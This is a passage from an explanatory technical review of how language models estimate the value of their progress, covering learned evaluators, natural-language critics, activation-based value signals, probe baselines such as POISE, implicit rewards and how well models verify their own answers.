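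In reinforcement learning, this kind of update is called a backup, and it ordinarily also adds the reward received along the way. Mendes and Ritter leave the reward out, so the only outside information is the pages, not whether the purchase was right. If the evaluator wrongly judges that a product meets the description, the update passes the mistake back to earlier pages. Taking the maximum also favours overestimates. If three equally good pages get ratings of 4, 6 and 8, the target is 8. Averaging five ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

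After training, the agent takes the proposed action that the evaluator rates highest. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the policy. In the rows without true rewards, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. LATS, an earlier method, searches a tree of possible actions using the shop's true rewards as a guide.

| Evaluator | Search | Success, 50 tasks | Success, 500 tasks |
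|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | best-rated action | 26% | 26.4% |
| Llama 8B, untrained | tree search | 34% | not run |
| Llama 8B trained for general reasoning | best-rated action | 24% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | best-rated action | 42% | 40.6% |
| Llama 8B after Self-Taught Lookahead | best-rated action | 46% | 36.6% |
| LATS (GPT-3.5 Turbo with true rewards) | tree search | 38% | not run |

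The gain from 26.4% to 36.6% on 500 tasks, after only 50 practice tasks, is solid evidence that the evaluator improved. The comparison with LATS is weaker evidence because 46% and 38% of 50 tasks are only 23 and 19 successes. True rewards remain valuable, since a larger agent that trained on them reached 50.5% on the full set. Human experts reached 59.6%.

The cost saving is clearer. Mendes and Ritter estimate that running their agent costs 37 times less than LATS and 10 times less than using GPT-4o to rate actions. The agent also visits about half as many pages as LATS and never has to press "Buy Now" to find out whether a product was right, which would cost money in a real shop.

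A second round of training lowered the WebShop agent's success rate to 26%. The evaluator had started to predict pages two steps ahead, and the second predicted page often didn't match the real site. After four rounds of training on the Game of 24, which is simpler to simulate, the evaluator matched or beat GPT-4o.

In Self-Taught Lookahead, the model that trains on its own outputs is an evaluator separate from the policy. The policy never changes, so it doesn't learn to judge its own progress, and the method isn't a form of self-reward.

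### Values written as text

Mendes and Ritter found that training the evaluator on written reasons mattered. Training it on target numbers alone raised success only from 30% to 34%, and adding the predicted next page gave 32%. When they also included the reason for that page's rating, success reached 42%. In Natural Language Reinforcement Learning, Feng and colleagues express the value itself as text.

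The usual way to learn values relies on the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

In words, the value of the present state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over everything that might happen next. Feng and colleagues replace the addition and the averaging in this equation with requests to a language model. The model merges a description of what just happened with a written evaluation of the next state, which replaces the addition. It then summarises several of these merged texts, which replaces the averaging.

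In tic-tac-toe, for example, one continuation might read "taking the centre blocks the opponent's diagonal", with the evaluation "X now threatens to win in two places". Another might end with the opponent forcing a draw. The summary might then be "taking the centre is strong because it usually creates two threats, but a careful opponent can still draw". Numerical updates converge on the true values under standard conditions if repeated often enough, but a written summary has no such guarantee and may leave out a rare disaster that an average would count.

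Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge positions in Breakthrough, a chess-like board game, on a 5 × 5 board. A strong search program played continuations from the positions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the summaries used to train the smaller model. The trained model identified which side was ahead with more than 85% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best of the untrained models, which included GPT-4o, and 50% for guessing. Language models' training data contains little about this version of the game, so the models had few human evaluations to draw on.

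The same approach also trained a policy for tic-tac-toe. One 8-billion-parameter model chose moves and another evaluated them, while the 70-billion-parameter model summarised finished games and used the evaluations to pick better moves. The policy's win rate against a random opponent rose from about 0.4 to 0.9, higher than PPO achieved with the same small model. The larger model did worse when playing alone, so its knowledge can explain at most part of the improvement, and the rest came from the results of real games.

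Summarising many complete attempts is feasible in tic-tac-toe but impractical for an agent that exchanges dozens of messages with a customer. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the model to predict a short summary of the future from the present state and a proposed action, using only one real step for each training example.

Suppose a customer-service agent refunds an order before checking the customer's identity, and the database accepts the refund. From this new state, the model predicts that the customer will leave satisfied but the attempt will fail for breaking the rules. A language model is then prompted to summarize the real step and the prediction together, with more emphasis on the real step. The model is trained to predict this summary from the earlier state and action. Each attempt receives a real score at the end, and over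 training these scores gradually influence the predictions for earlier steps.

The model then uses its prediction to criticise the action and propose a better one, such as asking for the customer's email address first. Training teaches the policy to choose the improved action straight away. The method uses a single set of weights to act, predict, criticise and revise, with a different prompt for each role, so it is the closest of these methods to the proposal that a model could be its own critic. A slowly updated copy of the weights generates the training targets, to stop the model's writing from degenerating as it learns from its own text.

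Hong and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, the game Twenty Questions and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. On shop tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, their method had a success rate of 0.42, compared with 0.32 for GRPO and 0.31 for PPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 0.56 for their method and 0.52 for PPO, so its relative advantage over the better of the two standard methods shrank from 31% to 8%. In Twenty Questions, the larger model won 32.1% of games with their method, compared with 25.6% with GRPO and 31.8% with a version of Feng and colleagues' method. The method had no advantage in mathematics, which is unsurprising because the whole solution counted as one action, leaving no later steps to predict.

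The researchers also tested the critic on its own. They used a separate language model to convert each critique into a probability of success, then measured how much of the variation in real results these probabilities explained. On shop tasks, the untrained critic explained 18% and the trained critic 33%, less than the 41% explained by a conventional critic that output a number.

The critique was more useful for writing a new action than for choosing among sampled ones. Hong and colleagues tried a version that sampled several actions and trained the policy on the one with the best evaluation. With the smaller model, its success rate on shop tasks was 0.29, against 0.42 for the full method, which uses the critique to write a new action. The new action can be one that the policy would rarely have tried, so the full method isn't limited to ranking what the policy has already proposed.

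### Critics that reason before giving a number

Shan and colleagues use a critic that still outputs a numerical estimate but reasons first. They argue that conventional critics perform badly partly because they must give their estimate immediately.

A conventional critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number after one pass through the network. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations, however long the problem is. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such shallow computations can solve TC⁰. The class P contains every problem a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Some of these problems seem to require long sequences of steps, each depending on the last. Checking a long calculation can be like this, since an early error changes every later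 line.

Earlier theorists had constructed decision problems in which finding the value of a state is as hard as any problem in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no conventional critic can compute all of these values exactly. Making the network wider doesn't help, because it still runs too few steps in sequence. Writing out its reasoning helps because each new token goes back into the network, so the number of steps grows with the length of the text.

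This explains why one-shot estimates could be hard, but it doesn't prove that they are in practice. It concerns exact values in the worst case, while training needs only decent estimates on ordinary problems. In the theory, the reasoning can also get longer as the problem grows, whereas these critics were limited to 1,024 tokens and averaged about 300.

The experiments fit the theory. At every model size, the critics that reasoned had lower errors than conventional ones. Their errors also varied less between runs and fell steadily as the models grew. But reasoning wasn't the only difference between the two kinds of critic. A conventional critic replaces the part of the network that produces words with one that produces a number, while the new critics kept it and could use more of what they had learned in pre-training.

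In the main experiment, the policy and the critic start as the same 8-billion-parameter model but are trained as separate copies. The critic reads the problem and the solution so far, along with the policy's size and recent success rate. It reasons in words, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get the estimate v. The critic's reward is 1 − (r − v)², where r is the policy's actual result, so the outside check on the final answer is used to train both the critic and the policy. The critic keeps training alongside the policy because its estimates would otherwise go out of date as the policy improved.

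In one example, the critic gave a correct partial solution a value of 0.6. The policy then wrongly dismissed a valid answer, and the critic lowered its estimate to 0.1. If the final answer is wrong and earns 0, the advantage before rescaling is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for the faulty step and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for the next step, whereas GRPO would have discouraged both equally.

The critic was also better than a conventional critic at comparing possible next steps, although still far from reliable. It picked the better of two candidates 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the conventional critic. It picked the best of eight 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the conventional critic and 12.5% by chance.

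Mistakes in the value estimate matter less in Shan and colleagues' method than in the others because it uses the critic's estimate only as a baseline. An inaccurate critic makes training noisier but doesn't bias it. In Tree of Thoughts and Self-Taught Lookahead, a wrong rating can directly cause the agent to take a bad action. In Natural Language Actor-Critic, a bad critique can lead to a worse action that the policy then learns to imitate.

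### Better evaluation or more computation?

All these methods spend extra computation on evaluation, so a higher score could come from the computation rather than from good judgement. To test this, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 100 ordinary attempts at each Game of 24 puzzle and counted a success if any attempt was right, which is equivalent to having a perfect checker choose the answer. The success rate was 49%, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, so evaluating partial solutions helped more than repeated attempts did. However, the comparison matched the number of partial or complete solutions explored, not the total amount of text generated.

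In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested separately how well models propose steps and how well they judge them. They gave one role to a program that was right a chosen percentage of the time and the other to an open model with 8, 27 or 70 billion parameters. Larger models were much better at proposing steps. In the Game of 24, all three sizes judged steps almost equally well, so most of the benefit of a larger model came from better proposals.

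Tree search also works poorly when the judge is inaccurate. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, found that tree search needs an evaluator that is at least 90% accurate to improve much on generating complete answers and choosing among them. This is partly because errors compound. If a search follows one path and its evaluator makes the right choice 90% of the time, it gets three choices in a row right 73% of the time and ten in a row only 35% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that they used only one model to propose answers, so the exact threshold may not apply elsewhere.

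WebShop gave the opposite result. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o as the policy made no significant difference, but changing the evaluator made a large one. The likely reason is that the two tasks are hard in different ways. In the Game of 24, fewer than a quarter of the first steps that models proposed could lead to a solution, so even a good evaluator often had few useful steps to choose from. In WebShop, Mendes and Ritter made the policy propose varied actions, so the proposals probably included a good one and the difficulty was recognising it.

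The WebShop results also separate the effects of more computation and better judgement more clearly than most results do. With the untrained evaluator, tree search raised success on the 50 tasks from 26% to 34%. Training the evaluator instead, without tree search, raised it to 46%. An evaluator of the same size that had been trained in general long-form reasoning did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Extra reasoning about a web page didn't help unless the model had learned where the page's links led.

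More computation can still improve accuracy when it brings in new information. In a maze experiment by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini evaluated moves after seeing where random continuations led. Scores closer to zero were better. One three-step continuation per move gave an average score of −17.9, hardly better than the −18.3 from evaluating moves directly, while eight continuations per move gave −11.2. In another maze, evaluating moves directly gave −33.6, worse than the −27.1 from using no evaluation, although scores in that condition varied widely.

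The evidence for critics that reason is mixed. After 200 training steps, the policy trained with a reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs and PPO with a conventional critic averaged 50.9%. The reasoning critic was tested in only one run, so its one-point lead over the conventional critic is suggestive at best. It also used about 4.5 times as much computation in total as GRPO, by Shan and colleagues' estimate. They report that GRPO had levelled off by then, which suggests that longer training wouldn't have closed the gap, but they didn't test whether GRPO would catch up if it used the extra computation to sample more answers to each problem.

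A more direct way to estimate value is to have the policy finish each partial solution several times and count the successes. This needs no critic, and the estimate reflects what the current policy can do. Shan and colleagues calculate that generating four completions at every step would take about twice as much computation per round of training as their critic.

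## Do models already carry an internal estimate of how well they are doing?

The methods described so far obtain a value estimate by having a model write one. A model might also form an estimate as it works, without putting it into words. Researchers have looked for such an estimate in models' activations and token probabilities. They have found activations that correlate with success, and changing these activations changes how confidently a model behaves. But the activations may reflect the model's belief that things are going well, which can be wrong.

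### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched for such a signal in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they used a guessing game. The player must rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and the only feedback is +1 or −1. After a success or five failures, the player gets a new paragraph with the same criterion.

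Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the player's part in 300 of these games, using 50 criteria. In each script, the player makes wrong guesses, discovers the criterion between the second and sixth paragraphs, and then succeeds on the first attempt every time. Qwen3-8B only read the finished games while the researchers recorded its activations.

They concentrated on the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the player now knows that the criterion is a dash and writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The rewrite meets the criterion only once the dash appears. The researchers therefore computed

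v = average over games of (mean activations after success − mean activations before success)

"After success" means the words after the dash, and "before success" means the words before it. The result, v, is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of possible activations, which Jiang and colleagues call the value axis. They score any new text by the cosine similarity between its activations and this direction, averaged over tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

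On 25 new criteria, the score separated words after success from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95. This is weak evidence by itself, because the words after success also come later in the paragraph, and a direction that only tracked position might separate them well too.

Tests on other tasks are more informative. The researchers had Qwen solve 455 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and then asked it 100 times per problem whether its answer was correct. The score just before the reply predicted which problems Qwen would usually say yes to, with an AUROC above 0.75. When the researchers supplied the reply themselves, "yes" scored higher than "no". The order reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply represent agreement.

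The score also dropped sharply just before Qwen backtracked. Of 4,550 attempts at the AIME problems, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", and these attempts had lower scores on average than the others at the same point in the text.

### What happens when researchers change the signal

To test whether Qwen uses the signal, which a correlation alone can't show, Jiang and colleagues added a multiple of the value axis to the model's activations at every token, a technique called steering. They then asked Qwen whether each of 400 partial AIME solutions would reach the right answer. Qwen said yes more often when steered towards high value and less often when steered towards low value. The effect again reversed when they reversed the question.

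Steering Qwen towards high value also made it backtrack less on mathematics problems and write shorter programs with fewer comments, while steering it towards low value made it backtrack more and fill its programs with rambling explanations. The axis therefore causally affects whether the model persists or reconsiders.

The added confidence may be unjustified. In one published example, Qwen had to write a program that decides whether sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Steering towards high value removed the type hints (labels for the kind of data a function expects) but left the algorithm unchanged. The algorithm is wrong with or without steering, because it rules out turning "ba" into "ab", even though sorting the two letters does this.

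### Reward and punishment in a maze

Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the value axis comes from pre-training or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) give evidence on this for a similar signal in *How's it going?*. They trained several language models to move through a maze made of emoji, chosen to have no obvious emotional associations. According to *functional-wellbeing*, davidafrica's replication of the study, the models earned 20 points for reaching a set square emoji, lost 10 for reaching a card index emoji and lost 0.1 for each step along a path of receipt emoji.

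Han and colleagues extracted two directions from the trained models, one from moves that led to reward and one from moves that led to punishment. The punishment direction raised the probability of words about failure and impossibility, and it resembled the models' representations of negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping the emoji that brought reward and punishment gave similar results, so the effects didn't come from the emoji's meanings.

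The reward and punishment directions were also nearly opposite. Comparing only rewarded and punished moves would have guaranteed this, since each direction would be the other with its sign reversed, so the researchers also included moves that ended on a neutral receipt. A reader asked whether pooling these moves with the others could still explain the result. Han answered in a discussion of *How's it going?* that the directions remained nearly opposite when the team compared rewarded moves with neutral ones alone.

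In the replication, davidafrica found that the cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.54 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and −0.86 in a 14-billion-parameter one. It was +0.09 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that never mastered the maze, and +0.15 in the larger Qwen model early in training. The two directions therefore seem to become opposed as a model learns which moves are good, although three models are too few to be sure.

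In the most important test, Han and colleagues took the directions from a maze-trained model and used them to steer the original model, which had never seen the maze. The effects on mood, backtracking, confidence and refusal still appeared, even in models that had only been pre-trained. Maze training seems to have connected the set square and the card index to a distinction between good and bad that the model already had. Han and colleagues call this distinction functional welfare, meaning how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

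Models could plausibly learn such a distinction in pre-training, because what a person writes next often depends on whether things are going well for them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make this argument about emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They extracted directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, from stories the model had written. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud.

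The activities it preferred tended to activate the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71), and those it avoided tended to activate "hostile" (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. So a much larger model also has internal evaluations that affect its choices. But these directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that they don't by themselves track the assistant's own state over time.

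### Success, or belief in success?

A value estimate should depend on the chance of success. The AIME tests mostly compare the value axis with Qwen's statements and behavior, so they show that the axis tracks Qwen's confidence that it will succeed. Such a signal will also be high when Qwen is confident in a wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing actual success by giving Qwen correct and damaged solutions to 225 programming problems. The correct versions scored higher on average. Shuffling the program's lines produced the largest gap, 1.05 standard deviations. Replacing variable names with single letters produced the next largest, 0.69, although this only makes a program harder to read and doesn't stop it from working. Real bugs and syntax errors produced smaller gaps. The score therefore depends partly on whether code looks orderly, and less on whether it runs correctly.

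Training can also shift the score without changing the chance of success. The researchers trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a list. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred word had the highest value score in 21% of trials before training, about chance level, and in 36.2% afterwards. Its score also rose in ordinary sentences, more than 20 times as much as the scores of other words.

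This had a side effect when the researchers asked these models to use the preferred word in function and variable names. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it. Using a preferred word such as "accordion" as a variable name made the models write as if they were more confident, although it doesn't make a program more likely to work.

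The score may also combine the chance of success with how clearly the task defines success. Among prompts sent to a public chatbot site, the highest-scoring tended to be requests to extract specific facts from a passage in a fixed format. Questions such as "is Taiwan China?" scored among the lowest. The pattern was absent in the version of Qwen that had only been pre-trained, so later training seems to have produced it.

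The maze study has better evidence of a link to success. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the reward direction was more active on right answers and the punishment direction on wrong ones. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the signal contains some information about correctness that the model's confidence doesn't.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Jiang and colleagues found a similar axis in a 49-billion-parameter model, but ran their steering tests on Qwen3-8B. They also caution that there are many reasonable ways to construct such an axis, and that theirs may include features specific to the guessing game.

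### Training a model with its own activations

A developer who has graded answers can fit the estimate to actual success instead of relying on the model's belief being accurate. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning. Its method, POISE, uses the estimate as the baseline, which PPO gets from a separate critic and GRPO from a group average.

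POISE uses a linear regression probe to predict the policy's success rate on a problem. The probe takes a weighted sum of the policy's activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, and of three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens. The policy already computes these inputs during training, so the probe adds very little computation.

However, an estimate based on an answer's own activations can't safely serve as that answer's baseline. For a prompt x and an answer y, the baseline b contributes this term to the average training update, apart from its sign:

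E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b ∇Σ π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving answer y, and ∇ is the gradient, which describes how a quantity changes as the model's weights change. This cancellation keeps an ordinary baseline from biasing the training, but b can move outside the sum only if it doesn't depend on y. If a probe could tell perfectly from the activations whether an answer was right, its baseline would equal the reward, 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

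POISE solves this by sampling two answers to each problem and swapping their estimates. If the second answer's activations give an estimate of 0.6, the first answer has an advantage of +0.4 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. The two answers are sampled independently, so the second carries no information about the first beyond what the prompt already determines. In a test on mathematics problems, removing the swap lowered the average score from 50.1% to 40.7%.

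For each of the two answers, the probe takes its inputs from that answer and is trained to predict whether the other was correct. It therefore learns to predict how often the policy solves the problem, which is the value at the prompt, rather than whether one particular answer is correct. An outside check still determines whether each answer is correct, and the probe keeps learning as the policy changes.

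Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a critic as large as the policy, across four policies and five problem sets. The probe had the smaller average error in 16 of the 20 combinations, including four of the five for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The probe's predictions for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of math problems had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.68 for the critic's predictions.

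The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it had information from an attempt to solve the problem, while the critic saw only the problem. The policy's activations contain much more information about a problem's difficulty after an attempt than before one. In a separate test on the same Qwen model, activations from the prompt alone gave a correlation of 0.57, while activations from the end of the reasoning gave 0.82.

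The main training experiment covered mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and predicting what code does. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO, and RLOO samples two answers and uses the actual result of each as the baseline for the other.

| Method | Answers per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50.16 | 34.79 |
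| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

RLOO and POISE differ only in the baseline, so the gap of about 1.6 points between them measures what the probe adds. POISE's lead over DAPO has a second source. Both methods use 512 answers in each training step, but POISE spreads them over 256 problems and DAPO over 64. With N answers in total and m answers per problem, the variance of the training update is

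(W + mD) / N

where W is the variation between answers to the same problem and D is the variation between problems. Moving from two answers per problem to eight makes the second part four times as large. This matters most when the problems are very different from each other, as they are here.

On mathematics alone, POISE mainly shortened training. In an earlier version of the study, Choi and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B averaged 50.0% on seven competitions after 36 hours of training with POISE, and 50.8% after 49 hours with DAPO. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 30.3% after 18 hours with POISE and 29.6% after 24 hours with DAPO. These differences in accuracy are small, as is POISE's lead over PPO in the larger experiment, and confirming them would take repeated runs.

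POISE makes one estimate per problem, so every token in an answer receives the same advantage, as in GRPO. It therefore doesn't yet provide the step-by-step credit that makes self-evaluation attractive. Choi and colleagues leave estimates for individual tokens, and for agents that work over many turns, to future research.

### The reward implied by a model's probabilities

A model's probabilities also contain a kind of evaluation, which follows from the mathematics of preference training. Suppose a developer wants a model to earn a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The usual objective subtracts a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. The policy that maximises this objective is

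π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The remaining term is the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If β is 0.1 and training triples the probability of one answer while halving that of another, their implicit rewards are +0.11 and −0.07. DPO adjusts the model until these rewards fit people's choices between answers, so it needs no separate reward model.

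This gives one number for a whole answer. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the idea to single tokens. Writing a token leads to exactly one next state, so the reward for a token is

r(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s′)

where s′ is the text with the new token added, and the stars indicate values for the best possible policy rather than the current one. At the last token nothing follows, so the action value equals the reward. Working backwards from there, each reward determines one action value and each action value determines one reward. A complete set of token rewards and a complete set of optimal action values therefore contain the same information. If the objective also favours keeping the choice of tokens varied, the best policy's log-probabilities, multiplied by a constant, are its advantages. In that sense, a language model's output already contains a critic for every token.

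*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from models trained on preferences to models trained on examples. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The paper shows that one form of it is equivalent to ordinary next-token training with an extra term that links the values of successive states, and it extracts rewards from models trained this way.

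However, an implicit reward does not amount to a sense of how a task is going. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a model that confidently prefers a wrong answer to a right one can have an implicit reward that ranks the wrong answer higher. Training the model further on that reward, with the same reference model and penalty, would leave it unchanged. The implicit reward also differs from the value axis. After DPO, the models trained by Jiang and colleagues chose the preferred word 88% of the time, but that word had the highest value score in only 36.2% of trials.

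Implicit rewards are also sensitive to exact wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the implicit reward of another. Its formula for this change compares the two answers token by token, with a weight that depends on whether the tokens match. If a model could only write "yes" or "correct" and gave them equal probability, the weight would be +0.5 when the two answers used the same word and −0.5 when they used different words. Training the model to prefer "yes" would then lower the implicit reward of "correct", even when the two words mean the same thing.

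## How well can a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

The activations that track a model's success also track its confidence, which can be misplaced. Researchers have compared models' self-evaluations with outside checks on factual questions, science problems, mathematical proofs and research proposals. Models are fairly good judges when they can redo part of the work, but poor ones when a mistake comes from a false belief. In one test of research judgement, the best model did only slightly better than chance.

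### Confidence and self-correction

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability a model gave to "true", which they called P(True), is an estimate of reward, and it was often a useful guide to whether the answer was right. They also studied P(IK), short for "I know", an estimate of value in which the model gives the probability that it can answer a question before committing to any particular answer.

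A year later, Huang and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their own reasoning and fix any mistakes, without telling them whether the answer was wrong. The models' answers didn't improve, and sometimes got worse.

Both results can be true, because a model can rightly doubt an answer and still fail to correct it. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 questions right and, on review, doubt 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 16 of its 80 right ones, which separates the two fairly well. When it answers those 31 questions again, it corrects 6 of the wrong answers but gets 8 of the right ones wrong, so its score falls to 78. Its doubts would still help a person checking the work, since the 31 doubted answers include three-quarters of the errors.

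Models have changed since then. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding expired if its effect is now at most a fifth of its original size. Of the 50 findings, 22 have expired, including five of the nine about reasoning. One expired finding is that models abandon correct answers when challenged. This weakness is closely related to changing right answers to wrong ones during self-correction. If the model in the example changed only 2 right answers to wrong ones instead of 8, reviewing its work would raise its score to 84.

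Reasoning training has also led models to do much of their correction before they finish an answer. When the reward depends on the final answer, a model benefits from catching mistakes while it is still working, as in the backtracking that Jiang and colleagues observed in Qwen3-8B. A finished answer from such a model may already include several rounds of self-correction, so asking for another round tests the model only on the mistakes it missed earlier, which are likely to be the hardest for it to detect.

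### When checking is easier than answering

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. The gap is large when checking an answer takes less work than finding it. For example, a model solving x³ − 5x² − 9x − 35 = 0 has to find a factor or search for a number that fits, but to check x = 7 it only has to work out that 343 − 245 − 63 − 35 is 0. The check also doesn't depend on how the model found the answer, so an error in the original reasoning doesn't carry over.

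Checking the answer to a question such as "In what year did this treaty take effect?" is the same problem as answering it. The model has nothing to substitute the answer into, and if it remembers the wrong year, it will rely on the same memory when it checks.

Recognising a fact can still be easier than recalling it, as when someone picks a forgotten name out of a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap arises. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so that none could have been in the models' earlier training data. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. Then they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training text.

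The models learned to verify the facts before they learned to state them. With enough training, most of them closed the gap between the two abilities. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the gap opened again, because the models lost the ability to state the old facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. A developer wouldn't notice this from the training loss, the usual measure of progress, because it can fall smoothly while the gap opens and closes.

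Davidson and colleagues also changed some facts partway through training. The models soon gave only the new answer to open questions, but they still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one when asked to check it, probably because nothing in the training text contradicted the old answer. News reports also tend to leave this out. An article about a company's new chief executive rarely states that no one else holds the job. A model trained this way can give an up-to-date answer but can't catch an outdated one by checking it.

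GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, two much larger commercial models, showed a similar pattern on real S&P 500 closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented events, the models could neither state the number nor verify it. With more coverage, they could verify it but not state it, and with plenty of coverage they could do both. They never fully reached this last stage for lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw.

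In these experiments, the wrong answers came from the researchers, not the models. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". A model's own wrong answer is usually the wrong answer it finds most plausible, so these results probably overstate how well models would catch their own factual errors.

### How good does a checker have to be?

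The accuracy a checker needs depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If only 10% are wrong, a program that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so Davidson and colleagues count a checker as useful only if it does better than that. They subtract the accuracy of the best blanket policy from the accuracy of the checker:

gain = (1 − α) × A + α × R − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of candidates that are wrong, A is the rate at which the checker accepts right candidates and R is the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. If A and R are both 0.9 and α is 0.5, the gain is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With the same checker and α = 0.1, it is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

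Self-evaluation gets harder as models improve. A model that is right 98% of the time needs a checker that is more than 98% accurate, and its remaining errors are rarer and less obvious.

The rule is too strict for some purposes because it treats rejecting a right answer as just as bad as accepting a wrong one. If 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, the checker with no gain accepts 81 right answers and 1 wrong one. This reduces the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to about 1.2%, but the checker also rejects 9 right answers. A hospital might accept that trade, but a model that rewrites every rejected answer could easily ruin more answers than it fixes.

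### Asking a model about its own answer

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether asking a model directly gives a better signal of whether its answer is right than the probabilities it has already produced. The tests used five small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. ARC-Challenge has difficult questions that require reasoning, and TruthfulQA has questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.

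Each model first gave a probability to every option, averaged over the option's tokens so that long options weren't at a disadvantage, and the program took the highest as the model's answer. The program then showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct, with "True" or "False" as the only replies. The self-verification score is

c = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The model doesn't write reasoning at this stage, so the score reflects its immediate judgement. The table compares this score with the probability of the chosen option, which requires no extra computation. The figures are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance level.

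| Questions | Model | Probability of the answer | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen, 7 billion | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0.562 | 0.363 |

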